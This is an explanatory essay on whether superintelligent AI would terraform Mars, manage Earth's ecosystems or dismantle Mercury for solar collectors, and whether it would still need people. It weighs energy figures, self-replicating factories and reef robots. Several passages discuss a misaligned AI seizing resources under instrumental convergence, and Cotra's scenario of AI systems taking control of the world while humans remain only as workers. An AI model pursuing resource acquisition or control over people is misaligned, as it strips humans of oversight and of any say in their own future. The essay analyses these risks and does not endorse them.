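# Whether advanced AI would terraform planets or manage Earth's ecosystems, and whether it would need humans

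## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including science, engineering and planning. Writers who expect it to be built disagree about what it would do with planets. Some think it would make Mars habitable, or run Earth's climate, forests and seas. Others think it would instead use both planets as raw material. These writers also disagree about whether it would still need people, and for what.

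The definition covers only thinking. A superintelligence without mines, factories or robots could draw up an excellent plan for terraforming Mars but couldn't carry it out. Claims about what "machines" would do to planets are therefore about AI systems and the physical equipment they would use.

Terraforming means deliberately changing a planet's air, temperature and water so that Earth life can live on its open surface. Mars is the usual candidate. Its mean surface pressure is about 610 pascals, some 0.6% of Earth's, and its mean temperature is around −63 °C. The difficulty depends on the goal, and *Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026) sets out a series of increasingly ambitious ones. The first is liquid water that returns regularly to the open surface in some regions. The second is farming under cover, at roughly a tenth to a third of Earth's air pressure. The third is an open atmosphere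 of at least 6,270 pascals, about ten times what Mars has now. Below that pressure body fluids boil, so people need pressure suits, and even above it they might still need oxygen masks. The final goal is air that people can breathe outdoors.

Paraterraforming means making enclosed or covered areas habitable without changing the whole atmosphere. Turyshev finds it plausible on near-term industrial scales. He finds no credible route to a breathable atmosphere without centuries of planet-wide industry. The claim that AI will terraform Mars is therefore much more ambitious if it means a breathable atmosphere than if it means enclosed habitats.

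A planet's biosphere is all its living things and the parts of the planet they inhabit. An ecosystem is a smaller part of the biosphere, such as a lake or a forest with its soil, water and air. Managing an ecosystem means measuring its state, comparing that with the desired state, and acting on the difference. For example, a warden might count the deer and then set the hunting quota. Managing the whole Earth this way would also mean managing the climate, since temperature and rainfall determine what can live where.

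Terraforming and ecosystem management both aim at a living world, though terraforming starts with a planet that has little or no life. Taking a planet apart to build solar collectors would therefore be neither, even though it would change the planet far more.

### Could and would

"Would AI terraform Mars?" combines two questions, and people often assume that answering one answers the other. The first is whether machines could do such work, which depends on energy, materials and skill. The second is whether they would have any reason to do it, which depends on their goals.

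Making oxygen for Mars is an example of the "could" question. Turyshev calculates that an Earth-like amount would weigh about 820 trillion tonnes, and that making each kilogram from water takes at least 14.8 megajoules. Doing this over a thousand years would take about 380 terawatts of continuous power, very roughly twenty times what humanity uses today. A superintelligence might design better equipment and build it faster, but it would still need at least that minimum energy per kilogram to get oxygen from water.

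Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has made one of the strongest claims about AI's abilities. She imagines a stage at which the whole industry that builds and powers AI would produce more without its human workers. By then, she wrote in 2026, people would be "worse than useless" at any physical task whose success an outsider could check, such as terraforming a planet. Her forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, being best at terraforming would not give the machines a reason to do it.

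A goal here means any outcome a system chooses its actions to bring about, whether or not it feels anything. This definition avoids assuming that a machine wants things the way humans do. The standard treatment, *The Superintelligent Will* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal.

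Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" argues for two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care about human welfare, or only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, including survival, better technology and more resources.

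Few final goals would give an AI reason to make Mars breathable. It would need to value living worlds for themselves or be working for people who want one. Metal and energy, by contrast, are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, since it could use the surplus to build computers to plan for that region and defences to guard it. With self-copying spacecraft, it would need only one successful launch, because the copies would do the rest.

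He also notes that the argument is weaker where resources are hard to reach or rivals already hold them, and that it predicts an agent will seek resources, but not how. It gives no reason to expect an agent to choose Mars in particular.

A very intelligent system might not see that it is wrong to strip a living planet. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts, and even if nobody could fully grasp them without acting on them, a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps them. That seems right, but the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build. It implies that we can't infer that a system would be kind to forests just because it is very intelligent, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would be indifferent to forests or to us.

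Much then depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it reliably carries out human wishes, what it does with Mars depends on what people want, and people want different things. One government may want sealed towns there, another a breathable atmosphere, and a third may want everyone to leave the planet alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a similar example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Someone has to decide beforehand what the AI should do if the President's order conflicts with the Constitution.

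A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, but it need not hate anyone. An AI that only wanted to compute more decimals of pi would not be hostile to the Amazon, but it would have no use for it except as land and material. Misalignment also doesn't change the physics, so terraforming Mars would take the same mass of oxygen whether the machines served a government or their own goals.

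### What it would mean to need people

"Would AI need humans?" has several meanings too, and the answers can differ.

People might matter to intelligent machines as part of a living system the machines depend on. James Lovelock's *Novacene* (2019) contains the best-known argument of this kind, that such machines would need the living Earth. To show that they would also need people, an argument must establish both that the machines need the biosphere and that the part of it they need depends on people. The second claim needs separate support, because forests and plankton helped sustain the biosphere long before humans existed.

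The more familiar kind of need is for workers' physical labour and knowledge. Cotra suggests testing for it by asking how much output would fall if the people were removed. Today it would fall by 100% in every major sector of the economy. Without farmers, for example, no one would operate the ploughs and combine harvesters, and everyone would starve. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines each make the other productive. Knowing that AI does nine tenths of the work in an industry would therefore tell us little about whether the industry could run without people, because the rest may depend on the last tenth.

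Her test also distinguishes degrees of AI's need for humans. Machines reach what she calls "adequacy" when they can first produce anything at all without people, however slowly. They reach "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a computer playing alone beats a computer with a human partner, unless the human defers to it on every move.

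This kind of need can end, because engineers can work on removing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how that might happen. So far, adding machines has never produced runaway growth, because human labour eventually became the bottleneck. If AI could replace human guidance and robots could replace manual labour, factories could build more factories without that limit. People would still have to build the first capable robots, perhaps with AI systems designing the robots and managing the builders. The end point of this process is self-sufficient AI, Planned Obsolescence's term for AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

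Workers can be necessary without being in charge, and many human rulers have depended on people who had no say in how they were governed. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and hold it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

People might also be needed to choose the goals. This differs from needing them to keep pumps running or crops alive. An AI built to carry out human wishes depends on people having wishes, but a misaligned AI already has goals and does not need ours. The people concerned may still care most about having that choice, since terraforming Mars would not obviously be a success if nobody had asked for it.

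*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a partial answer, mostly about timing, to whether people could simply leave such choices to a well-behaved superintelligence. Some decisions come up before any superintelligence exists to help with them, and some opportunities close early. For example, two rival countries might agree now to share power whichever of them builds superintelligence first, because each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. The paper also suggests an agreement to send no settling probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that people could use superintelligent advice before deciding how to govern space. These are good reasons for humans to make certain choices early, but they don't prove that humans must keep making every choice forever.

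A fourth possibility is that an AI does not need people but keeps them because it values human welfare as a final goal. It might do all the work itself and still leave Earth fit for people to live on. Bostrom thinks engineers could build such a superintelligence through deliberate effort, though in 2012 he suspected that building one to calculate the decimals of pi would be easier. He warns against relying on an AI that treats people well only because doing so is useful, since it would stop once that was no longer true.

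### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

The question is much older than computers. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius.

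Butler treats machinery as a new kingdom of life. He traces it from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and says it is developing far faster than any animal or plant. He concludes that humans are making their own successors. We will one day be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", he says, and will probably be better off than we are now.

He says the machines will treat us kindly because they will need us. People will feed them, repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, help them reproduce. To show how much they would depend on us, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies and all foreign trade stops, causing a fearful loss of human life. If mankind were to cease, he says, the machines "would be as badly off or even worse". More than 160 years later, Cotra used nearly the same thought experiment, a plague that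 kills everyone, as her test for self-sufficient AI.

So the machines Butler describes need the people they keep. Humans are kept like livestock and tend the machines like stablehands, and they are safe because they are useful. Butler recognized that this dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought this was a long way off, but he observed that machinery was already helping to make machinery and that people had an interest in taking this further. He did not think being needed made people free, and wrote that more men every day were becoming slaves who tended machines. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

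Butler's comparison with farm animals is weaker than he suggests. Usefulness has kept cattle numerous without protecting individual cows from slaughter. He avoids this problem by claiming that our taste for meat has, on balance, made animals happier, and by pointing out that machines cannot eat us. He also never explains why the machines would rule the Earth. He says they will do so with "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants", but a ruler with no wants would have no reason to terraform Mars, tend a forest or keep a human.

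### What counts as evidence

No AI system today can terraform a planet, manage a biosphere or keep its own industry running without people, so nobody can answer these questions by studying an existing example. To survive and grow with no living humans, AI would need a very broad range of extreme capabilities. Cotra, who expects such systems sooner than most people do, wrote in January 2026 that AI clearly did not have them.

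We have physics, some small working systems and a lot of argument to go on. Physics is the firmest of the three. It sets minimum quantities of mass, energy and time, though Turyshev presents his figures as lower bounds rather than predictions of any particular Martian climate. A machine that looks after one small piece of an ecosystem proves that the job is possible at that size, but not that the method would work at millions of times the scale. Claims about what machines would have reason to do rest almost entirely on argument, and arguments about minds nobody has built deserve much less confidence than a calculation of how much an atmosphere weighs.

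## Self-replicating machines: watering Mars or taking Mercury apart

Human industry handles billions of tonnes of material a year. Giving Mars an ocean would take tens of quadrillions of tonnes of ice, and taking Mercury apart would require moving about ten thousand times as much material. Nobody could build enough equipment for either job one machine at a time. Plans on this scale therefore rely on self-replicating machines, which build copies of themselves, individually or as a set, from local materials and energy.

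The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed using self-replicating machines to water Mars. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later proposed using them to dismantle Mercury. The two plans need much the same technology, so what happens to a planet depends greatly on what the machines are for.

### Dyson's ice from Enceladus

Dyson described his plan in a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A small rocket lands one automaton, a machine that works without an operator, on Saturn's icy moon Enceladus. The automaton runs on the faint sunlight there and builds copies of itself from ice and dirt. Its descendants build miniature craft, each with a wide, thin sail pushed by sunlight. A catapult launches each craft off the moon with a small block of ice aboard. This takes little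 energy because the moon's gravity is weak.

The craft slowly escape Saturn's gravity, then fall towards the Sun until they meet Mars. A few years later, the Martian sky glitters with small meteors day and night. Their heat warms the air and then the frozen ground, rain falls for the first time in a billion years, and oceans begin to grow. Dyson thought Enceladus held enough ice to keep Mars warm for ten thousand years.

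Dyson assumed that Enceladus had 5% of the mass of Earth's oceans and was made of dirty snow all the way through. Spacecraft measurements have since put its mass at about 1.08 × 10²⁰ kilograms, nearly 8% of the oceans, and its average density at about 1.6 times that of water, so it must be mostly rock. Recent models give it a rocky core under about fifty kilometres of ice and water. That leaves about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of water in all, less than half of what Dyson was counting on.

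That is still plenty for an ocean. Spread evenly over Mars, the water would be about 230 metres deep, though it would actually collect in the lowlands and be deeper there.

It is more doubtful that the impacts would warm Mars enough. Ice that coasts from Saturn's orbit on the path with the lowest impact speed hits Mars at about 9 kilometres per second, releasing about 41 megajoules per kilogram. Over ten thousand years, this averages roughly 30 watts per square metre of Martian surface, about a quarter of the roughly 110 watts per square metre that Mars absorbs from sunlight. If nothing else changed, the mean temperature would rise from about −63 °C to about −50 °C, which is still far too cold for rain.

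Keeping Mars's average temperature at the melting point of ice by impacts alone would take about 200 watts per square metre, which would use up the ice in about 1,500 years. Ice that fell faster and more steeply would bring more heat per kilogram. Greenhouse gases would also help, but water alone would not supply the thick atmosphere Mars lacks. Dyson's plan would give Mars an ocean, but it would probably be frozen unless someone also changed the atmosphere.

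The sails are harder still. Using up the ice in ten thousand years means shipping about 100,000 tonnes every second. Sunlight at Saturn is only about 1% as strong as at Earth, and it pushes on a perfect mirror with about a ten-millionth of a newton per square metre. Lifting ice out of Saturn's gravity at that rate would take sails with a total area more than 20,000 times the surface of the Earth. Even a craft weighing just 10 grams per square metre of sail, cargo included, would need at least forty years to escape Saturn, so the first meteors would not reach Mars in "a few years".

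Without self-copying, such numbers would be absurd. Suppose one automaton and its sailing craft could ship one kilogram of ice per second, and each such system copied itself once a year. After 27 years there would be over 130 million systems, enough for the full flow.

The biggest discovery about Enceladus since 1970 is its ocean. NASA JPL's *Cassini Finds Global Ocean in Saturn's Moon Enceladus* (2015) announced that liquid water lies under the entire icy crust. *Enceladus's measured physical libration requires a global subsurface ocean* reports that researchers tracked surface points through seven years of spacecraft images and found that the moon wobbles by 0.12 degrees as it orbits Saturn, which is too much for a crust frozen solid to the core. Liquid water and vapour also spray from cracks near the south pole.

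Scientists are interested in buried seas partly because they might contain life, so shipping Enceladus to Mars could mean destroying one living world to start another. An AI that cared about life for its own sake would have to check for it before digging. The ocean also makes the automaton's job harder. If the rock has sunk to the bottom, the surface is nearly pure ice, with very little metal or silicon to build copies from.

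In Dyson's account, people programmed the automaton, and he assumed without discussion that they also chose its goal. He made the same assumption in his other examples. One was a rock-eating machine for Earth's deserts that turns sunlight into electricity and could multiply until the machines produced a hundred times the power output of the United States. Lawmakers allow it to spread on condition that each machine stores a record of the original landscape and can restore it. Another was a kit that grows into a complete set of basic industries for a developing country. The buyer must keep people out of the area until the kit has finished growing.

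So Dyson's machines need nobody's labour, and people would only get in the industrial kit's way, but someone has to say what to build. Dyson also thought people might not want many of these machines on Earth. Impearls' *Innumerable as the Starrs of Night* (2002) reprints a passage in which he suggests we might prefer to have corals and oysters collect minerals from the sea, even if machines would do it more efficiently. He thought self-replicating machinery belonged in the parts of the Solar System where people cannot live.

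### Growth by copying and the problem of closure

An old objection is that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself to do so. That description would be part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) explain in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts, with instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that don't match the instructions, and joins the rest into a duplicate with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the machine reads it once as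 instructions and then copies it. Von Neumann proved that a more abstract version, made of cells on a grid, could reproduce.

The machine in this story gets its parts ready-made, but a real one would have to make them. Engineers call this the problem of closure, which is whether a system can supply every material, part and process it needs to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same summer study, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that can make everything except its computer chips lacks matter closure, while one that can make everything but needs engineers on Earth to direct it lacks information closure. A factory with full closure can still take in sunlight and ore from outside.

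The NASA team sketched a factory for the Moon that would start from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig ore from a ring-shaped pit around the site. Chemical plants would separate the ore into elements, workshops would cast and cut parts, and more robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The first seed would be 120 metres across, draw about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year. The team chose 100 tons partly because it seemed a plausible load for NASA to land on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates meant as a proof of principle.

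After a year of setting up, one seed becomes two, and the number then doubles every year, to four, then eight. Freitas and Zachary say that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years and over four billion tons a year after eighteen, roughly humanity's entire industrial output when they wrote.

Those figures assume, generously, that all the existing factories work together on the next one. Two factories would then finish a third in six months, three would finish another in four months, and growth would run at about 2.7-fold a year. If the number of factories only doubled each year, the output after eighteen years would be about 13 million tons, some three hundred times less, but it would reach four billion tons about eight years later. Because growth is exponential, even slow machines could reach a very large output, provided that they can make every part of themselves.

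Meeting that condition can require processing a lot of soil. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to make a kilogram of new factory. For each element, they divided the share needed in the finished machines by the share in the soil, allowing for losses in extraction. The element with the highest ratio determines the total. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, while one redesigned to use only 18 elements would need 45.

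In every design they examined, the first 90% of the material required only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few per cent accounted for almost all the soil needed. Designers can therefore import the difficult items, called "vitamin parts", or simplify the machines so that they don't need them.

A factory still depends on people if they make its "vitamins", such as chips and bearings, on Earth, however many robots it has. Closure is the engineering side of whether AI could keep itself running alone. A superintelligence might provide the information closure by directing the work and redesigning the parts, but it would still need furnaces and chip plants that can make more furnaces and chip plants.

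Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the hardest step for probes that copy themselves from star to star is mining rock and building the copy, which enthusiasts usually cover in a single sentence. Peter Marinko is a metallurgist who has worked in industrial process engineering. On Earth, concentrating ore relies on water, air and gravity, which asteroids lack. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, but making those linings takes a furnace. Ordinary electrical wire has plastic insulation, which is made from oil, which comes from ancient life. Marinko also doubts that any machine would still work after a voyage of tens of thousands of years. He says he knows of no study that has worked through the process steps of even one full metalworking cycle.

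Marinko wrongly says the NASA study assumed 90–96% closure, with the rest supplied from Earth. Freitas and Merkle explain that this range came from earlier studies and that the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The team's seed included a 7-ton chip-making plant. But full closure was only a design goal, and Marinko's complaint that nobody has published a detailed process still stands. Chip-making has also become far more elaborate since 1980, although a lunar factory might get by with cruder chips.

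Some of his other objections depend on the destination. The Moon and Mercury have enough gravity to settle and sort material, while Enceladus has about 1% of Earth's gravity. The ageing problem matters much less for a journey of a few years within the Solar System. Readers replied that some asteroids are 3–5% organic matter, that chemists can make plastics from carbon and water without oil, and that glass can insulate wires. Marinko's follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), begins by crediting readers on carbon.

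Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is much more optimistic. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print simple computing circuits from similar materials. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) claims that lunar material plus some from asteroids would permit full physical closure, and it recommends simple machines over sophisticated ones. The printed motors are real progress, but they are still far from a factory that can make its own printers.

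Living things prove that physics allows self-replication from raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, call an acorn, which weighs about a gram, a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. The acorn is weaker evidence that machines could replicate on the Moon, because it gets its air, water and soil from an existing biosphere.

### Taking Mercury apart

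Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy still within reach. They estimated that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output, which gives the paper its title. To collect that energy, they proposed a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. It is named after the same Freeman Dyson. The collectors would need a lot of metal close to the Sun, and Mercury is mostly metal.

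Pulling all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity would take 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 80 minutes, but catching it requires collectors, and the metal for them is inside Mercury. The plan therefore starts with machines building one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They use the power to launch rock into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury so the machines there can launch more rock.

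Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight striking the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power, and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, while the rest goes into processing the material or is lost. They also assume that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors in the right orbit. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

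The paper's assumptions imply that power eventually doubles about every eight months, although the paper doesn't give this figure. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors yields about 3 gigawatts after losses. A tenth of that power lifts about 33 kilograms of rock a second, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the rock becomes collectors weighing just under 4 kilograms per square metre, so the first square kilometre supplies enough rock for about four square metres of new collector every second, or more than 600 square kilometres in five years. The rock takes five years to process into working collectors, so power rises in steps before the growth becomes smooth.

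Energy is so plentiful in this scheme that processing time limits the speed, and the five-year estimate for processing is also the figure that most depends on machines nobody has designed. If processing took fifty years, the same arithmetic would give somewhat over two centuries. That is not clearly faster than giving Mars breathable air, which Turyshev thinks would take centuries of planet-wide industry. Closure is even less certain, because Armstrong and Sandberg simply assume that people can eventually automate any task that can be done at all, citing the NASA lunar factory in support. Iron for the collectors is the easy part on Mercury, but Marinko's questions about furnace linings, insulation and chips apply there too.

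The best objection to the 31-year estimate is heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use becomes waste heat, and a planet in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that admires the original paper, calculates that if all the Sun's output went into heating Mercury, the surface would settle at about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

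The plan's schedule implies a peak power of roughly 6 × 10²³ watts, about a six-hundredth of the Sun's output. If all of that became heat on Mercury's surface, the surface would reach about 19,000 kelvin. The launchers would vaporize at a much lower temperature.

Dismantling Mercury takes longer if its surface is kept cooler. The essay assumes, generously, that lifting rock produces only one joule of heat for each joule spent. The job would then take about fifty years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, but more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin, where ordinary machinery might conceivably survive. Pumping the heat into Mercury's interior wouldn't solve the problem, because at full solar power the whole planet would warm by more than a degree every second. A more promising idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up for passing satellites to catch, so that much of the heat ends up in the satellites,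 which can cool off in space.

Critics also doubted that enough power could reach Mercury. Mirrors and lenses cannot focus sunlight to a spot hotter than the surface of the Sun, so they could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to a body of Mercury's size, less than a hundredth of the planned peak. Sandberg replied that the collectors would instead turn sunlight into electricity and send it to Mercury as microwaves, losing some but not most of the energy on the way. He is right about the physics. The limit applies to concentrating heat, not to electricity, which is why a welder's arc can be far hotter than the furnace in the power station that feeds it.

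This answers the objection about delivery but not the one about heat. Sandberg accepted that waste heat was a real difficulty and might slow mining that was too concentrated in one place. He now prefers a design that replaces heavy orbiting collectors with sheets of foil so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. These would need so much less material that he could use only the biggest asteroids and leave Mercury alone.

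The arithmetic supports him, since foil weighing about a gram per square metre could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance using around 2% of the asteroid belt's mass. Asteroids are also easier to mine without overheating, because they are small and far apart. The case for building a Dyson swarm has therefore become stronger since 2013, though there is now less reason to start with Mercury.

### Which would a machine choose?

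A machine whose goal was to collect energy would dismantle Mercury rather than terraform Mars. A finished swarm, at Armstrong and Sandberg's one-third efficiency, would collect enough energy to lift all of Mercury in about four hours. It would recover the energy used in the whole project, including processing and losses, in under two days, and the Sun will shine for billions more years. Making an Earth-like amount of oxygen for Mars would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules, based on Turyshev's figure per kilogram. That is about 150,000 times less than dismantling Mercury would take, but the machine would get none of the energy back, and the oxygen would rust iron in material it could use for building.

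The same goes for a machine that wanted matter or computation. Computers need power, materials and somewhere to dump waste heat. A thicker atmosphere might help to cool machines on the ground, but they would not need it to be breathable. If Bostrom is right that agents with very different goals would want many of the same resources, they would be more likely to build solar collectors than to terraform planets.

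It is less clear that such machines would take planets apart. If Sandberg's foil would work, a machine that wanted only the Sun's light could collect it with foil made from asteroids and leave the planets alone. A machine that wanted unlimited matter would have a reason to dismantle planets, including Mars. A full swarm could supply enough energy to dismantle Mars in well under a day, although getting rid of the heat would take far longer.

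An AI that wanted a living Mars, whether for itself or for people it served, could still build the swarm. At one-third efficiency, a full swarm would take about a tenth of a second to collect the energy needed to make Mars's oxygen. The AI could sensibly build the swarm first and then use a small fraction of its power on Mars, as long as it left gaps for sunlight to reach Mars and Earth. So mining Mercury would not show that the machines were indifferent to life, and how they later used the power would be much better evidence.

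The desire to give people somewhere pleasant to live is not enough to justify terraforming, though, because they could live in orbit instead. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building homes there in the 1970s. Ellery describes O'Neill's design as a pair of linked cylinders, each 6.4 kilometres across and 26 kilometres long, with farms, lakes, savannah and housing for 200,000 people. Mirrors control day and night. The cylinders turn about once every two minutes, which presses people against the inner wall with nearly the force of Earth's gravity. Gravity on Mars is only 38% of Earth's, and giving the planet a new atmosphere would not change that.

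Orbital habitats use material far more efficiently than planets. People can live only on the surface of a planet, and the rest of its mass does little except provide gravity. Mars has over four million tonnes of rock for every square metre of its surface, while a habitat might need about ten tonnes per square metre if it shielded people as well as Earth's atmosphere does. At that rate, the asteroid belt could provide more than 1,500 times the land area of Mars. People could also move into each habitat as soon as it was finished, whereas settlers on Mars would need masks outdoors until the whole planet had breathable air.

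An AI whose only aim was to house as many people as possible in comfort should therefore build habitats and either leave Mars as it is or use it for building material. Terraforming has to offer something that a well-made habitat can't, and one possibility is permanence. A habitat needs someone to keep it spinning, sealed and lit, whereas a planet would keep its gravity and most of its air for a very long time after the machines stopped. People who didn't want to depend on machines for every breath might reasonably prefer a planet. Others might want wild country that nobody designed or maintains, though a terraformed Mars would have been designed at the start.

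Centauri Dreams' *‘A Terrible Beauty’ Among the Stars* describes Dyson's view that settlers should establish a hardy local ecology, with grass, trees and animals, before people move in. He saw no future in people "tramping around in clumsy spacesuits" on dead ground. He didn't think this required a second Earth, or even a planet. He imagined engineers designing warm-blooded plants that could gather sunlight in the outer Solar System, and whole communities of living things fit for moons and comets. On that view, adapting life to Mars would be simpler than terraforming the planet. The remaining reason to give Mars a breathable atmosphere would be a specific wish for people to walk about in the open there.

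## Machines that manage ecosystems today

People already use robots and software to help manage small parts of Earth's ecosystems, though nobody has terraformed a planet. So far, the machines are better at detection and calculation than at physical work, and they depend on people to define a good result.

### Robots that kill starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral and is native to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Its numbers sometimes rise sharply, and an outbreak can kill 90% of the living coral on a reef, according to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Synthesis and Impact Report* (2025). Divers once had to inject each starfish more than ten times to kill it. In 2014 James Cook University released a treatment, bile salts, that needs only one injection. The new treatment prompted engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) to try automating the job, according to QUT's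 *Eliminating invasive reef species*.

Their first robot, COTSbot, is a 30-kilogram submarine 1.35 metres long. When QUT (2015) announced its first sea trials, the robot had stereo cameras for judging depth, five thrusters and an arm for injecting bile salts. Image-recognition software checks the camera's pictures for starfish. When the software finds one, the arm injects it. The encounter takes five seconds, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. QUT designed COTSbot to search for up to eight hours and deliver more than 200 doses.

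Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that COTSbot at first sent its pictures to a boat, where researchers checked every starfish and approved each injection. They later let it work on its own but kept watching it.

QUT says the system detects the starfish with 99.4% accuracy, but it can only detect those that appear in its camera images. Crown-of-thorns starfish are most active at night and often hide in crevices during the day, so a robot could recognise nearly every starfish it photographed and still miss most of those on the reef.

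In 2018 QUT announced a successor, RangerBot, which one person can launch and operate with a tablet. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* says that COTSbot had proved it could detect and kill starfish without damaging the reef, but neither robot came into wide use. For *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef* (2024), Alicia Dunn searched online and found no video of either robot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Her article was a draft and she works for a firm that makes a rival drone, but according to QUT's own page, human divers still do the injecting. QUT now also advertises RangerBot's ability to carry three million coral larvae to damaged reefs in three hours.

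Today five or six ships with more than 100 trained crew work along the Great Barrier Reef, and their divers kill the starfish by hand. Each year they protect several hundred of the more than 3,000 reefs. Trask (2025), in *Cook Islands wages war on 'plague' of hungry starfish*, describes volunteers hunting the starfish with wooden spears.

AI is instead used to find the starfish. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021) describes the traditional survey method, in which a boat tows a snorkeller who looks at the reef. Li, Liu and colleagues built software that spots starfish in underwater images as the survey team collects them, to help experts identify more starfish (*A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys*, 2022). The Great Barrier Reef Foundation has since funded a camera system that locates starfish and the scars they leave on coral, and directs the divers to them.

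Dunn's figures suggest that robots would be more useful for finding starfish than for killing them. By one official count, divers killed 320,000 starfish in 43,000 hours, or one every eight minutes, at a cost of 41 million Australian dollars, or about $128 each. In 2023–24 they killed only 50,227 in 16,657 hours, or one every twenty minutes. An injection takes seconds, so divers must spend most of that time finding and reaching the animals, and faster killing would save very little. Robots might still do better than divers by working at night and in deeper water, but nobody has shown this on a large scale.

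Finding the starfish early matters because each female lays about 65 million eggs a year, according to The Nation's *Scientists tackle starfish plagues on Great Barrier Reef*. Culling works best when starfish are few, but survey methods are least accurate then.

People also decide what the programme is for. The starfish belongs on the reef, so the aim is to limit its numbers rather than exterminate it, and someone has to choose the limit and decide which reefs to protect first. Restricting fishing might also suppress outbreaks, because a fish called the spangled emperor eats adult starfish. Nutrients that wash off the land have made outbreaks worse since the 1960s, so changes on land might help too. A robot built to inject starfish can't weigh these options, but a machine in charge of the whole reef would have to, and some of its choices would cost fishers or farmers money.

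### Learning how many fish to catch

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose between actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) explains it in terms of an agent, which is the program that makes decisions, and an environment, which is usually a simulation. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and then receives a numerical reward.

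Suppose a lake can support 100 tonnes of fish. With 50 tonnes in the water, the stock grows by 12.5 tonnes a year, but with 90 tonnes it grows by only 4.5, because food runs short. The state is the weight of fish in the lake, the action is this year's catch, and the reward is the tonnes caught. Catching all 50 tonnes at once leaves nothing to catch later, while catching only the yearly growth gives the same total reward in four years and leaves the stock intact.

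An agent learns this by trying different catches in the simulation and gradually favouring those that led to a high total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each observation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward in year t. The number γ, which is at most 1, determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a tonne caught ten years from now counts about a third as much as a tonne caught today. In the lake example, whoever chooses γ may decide whether the fish survive, because emptying the lake scores higher than harvesting the growth forever if γ is below 0.8.

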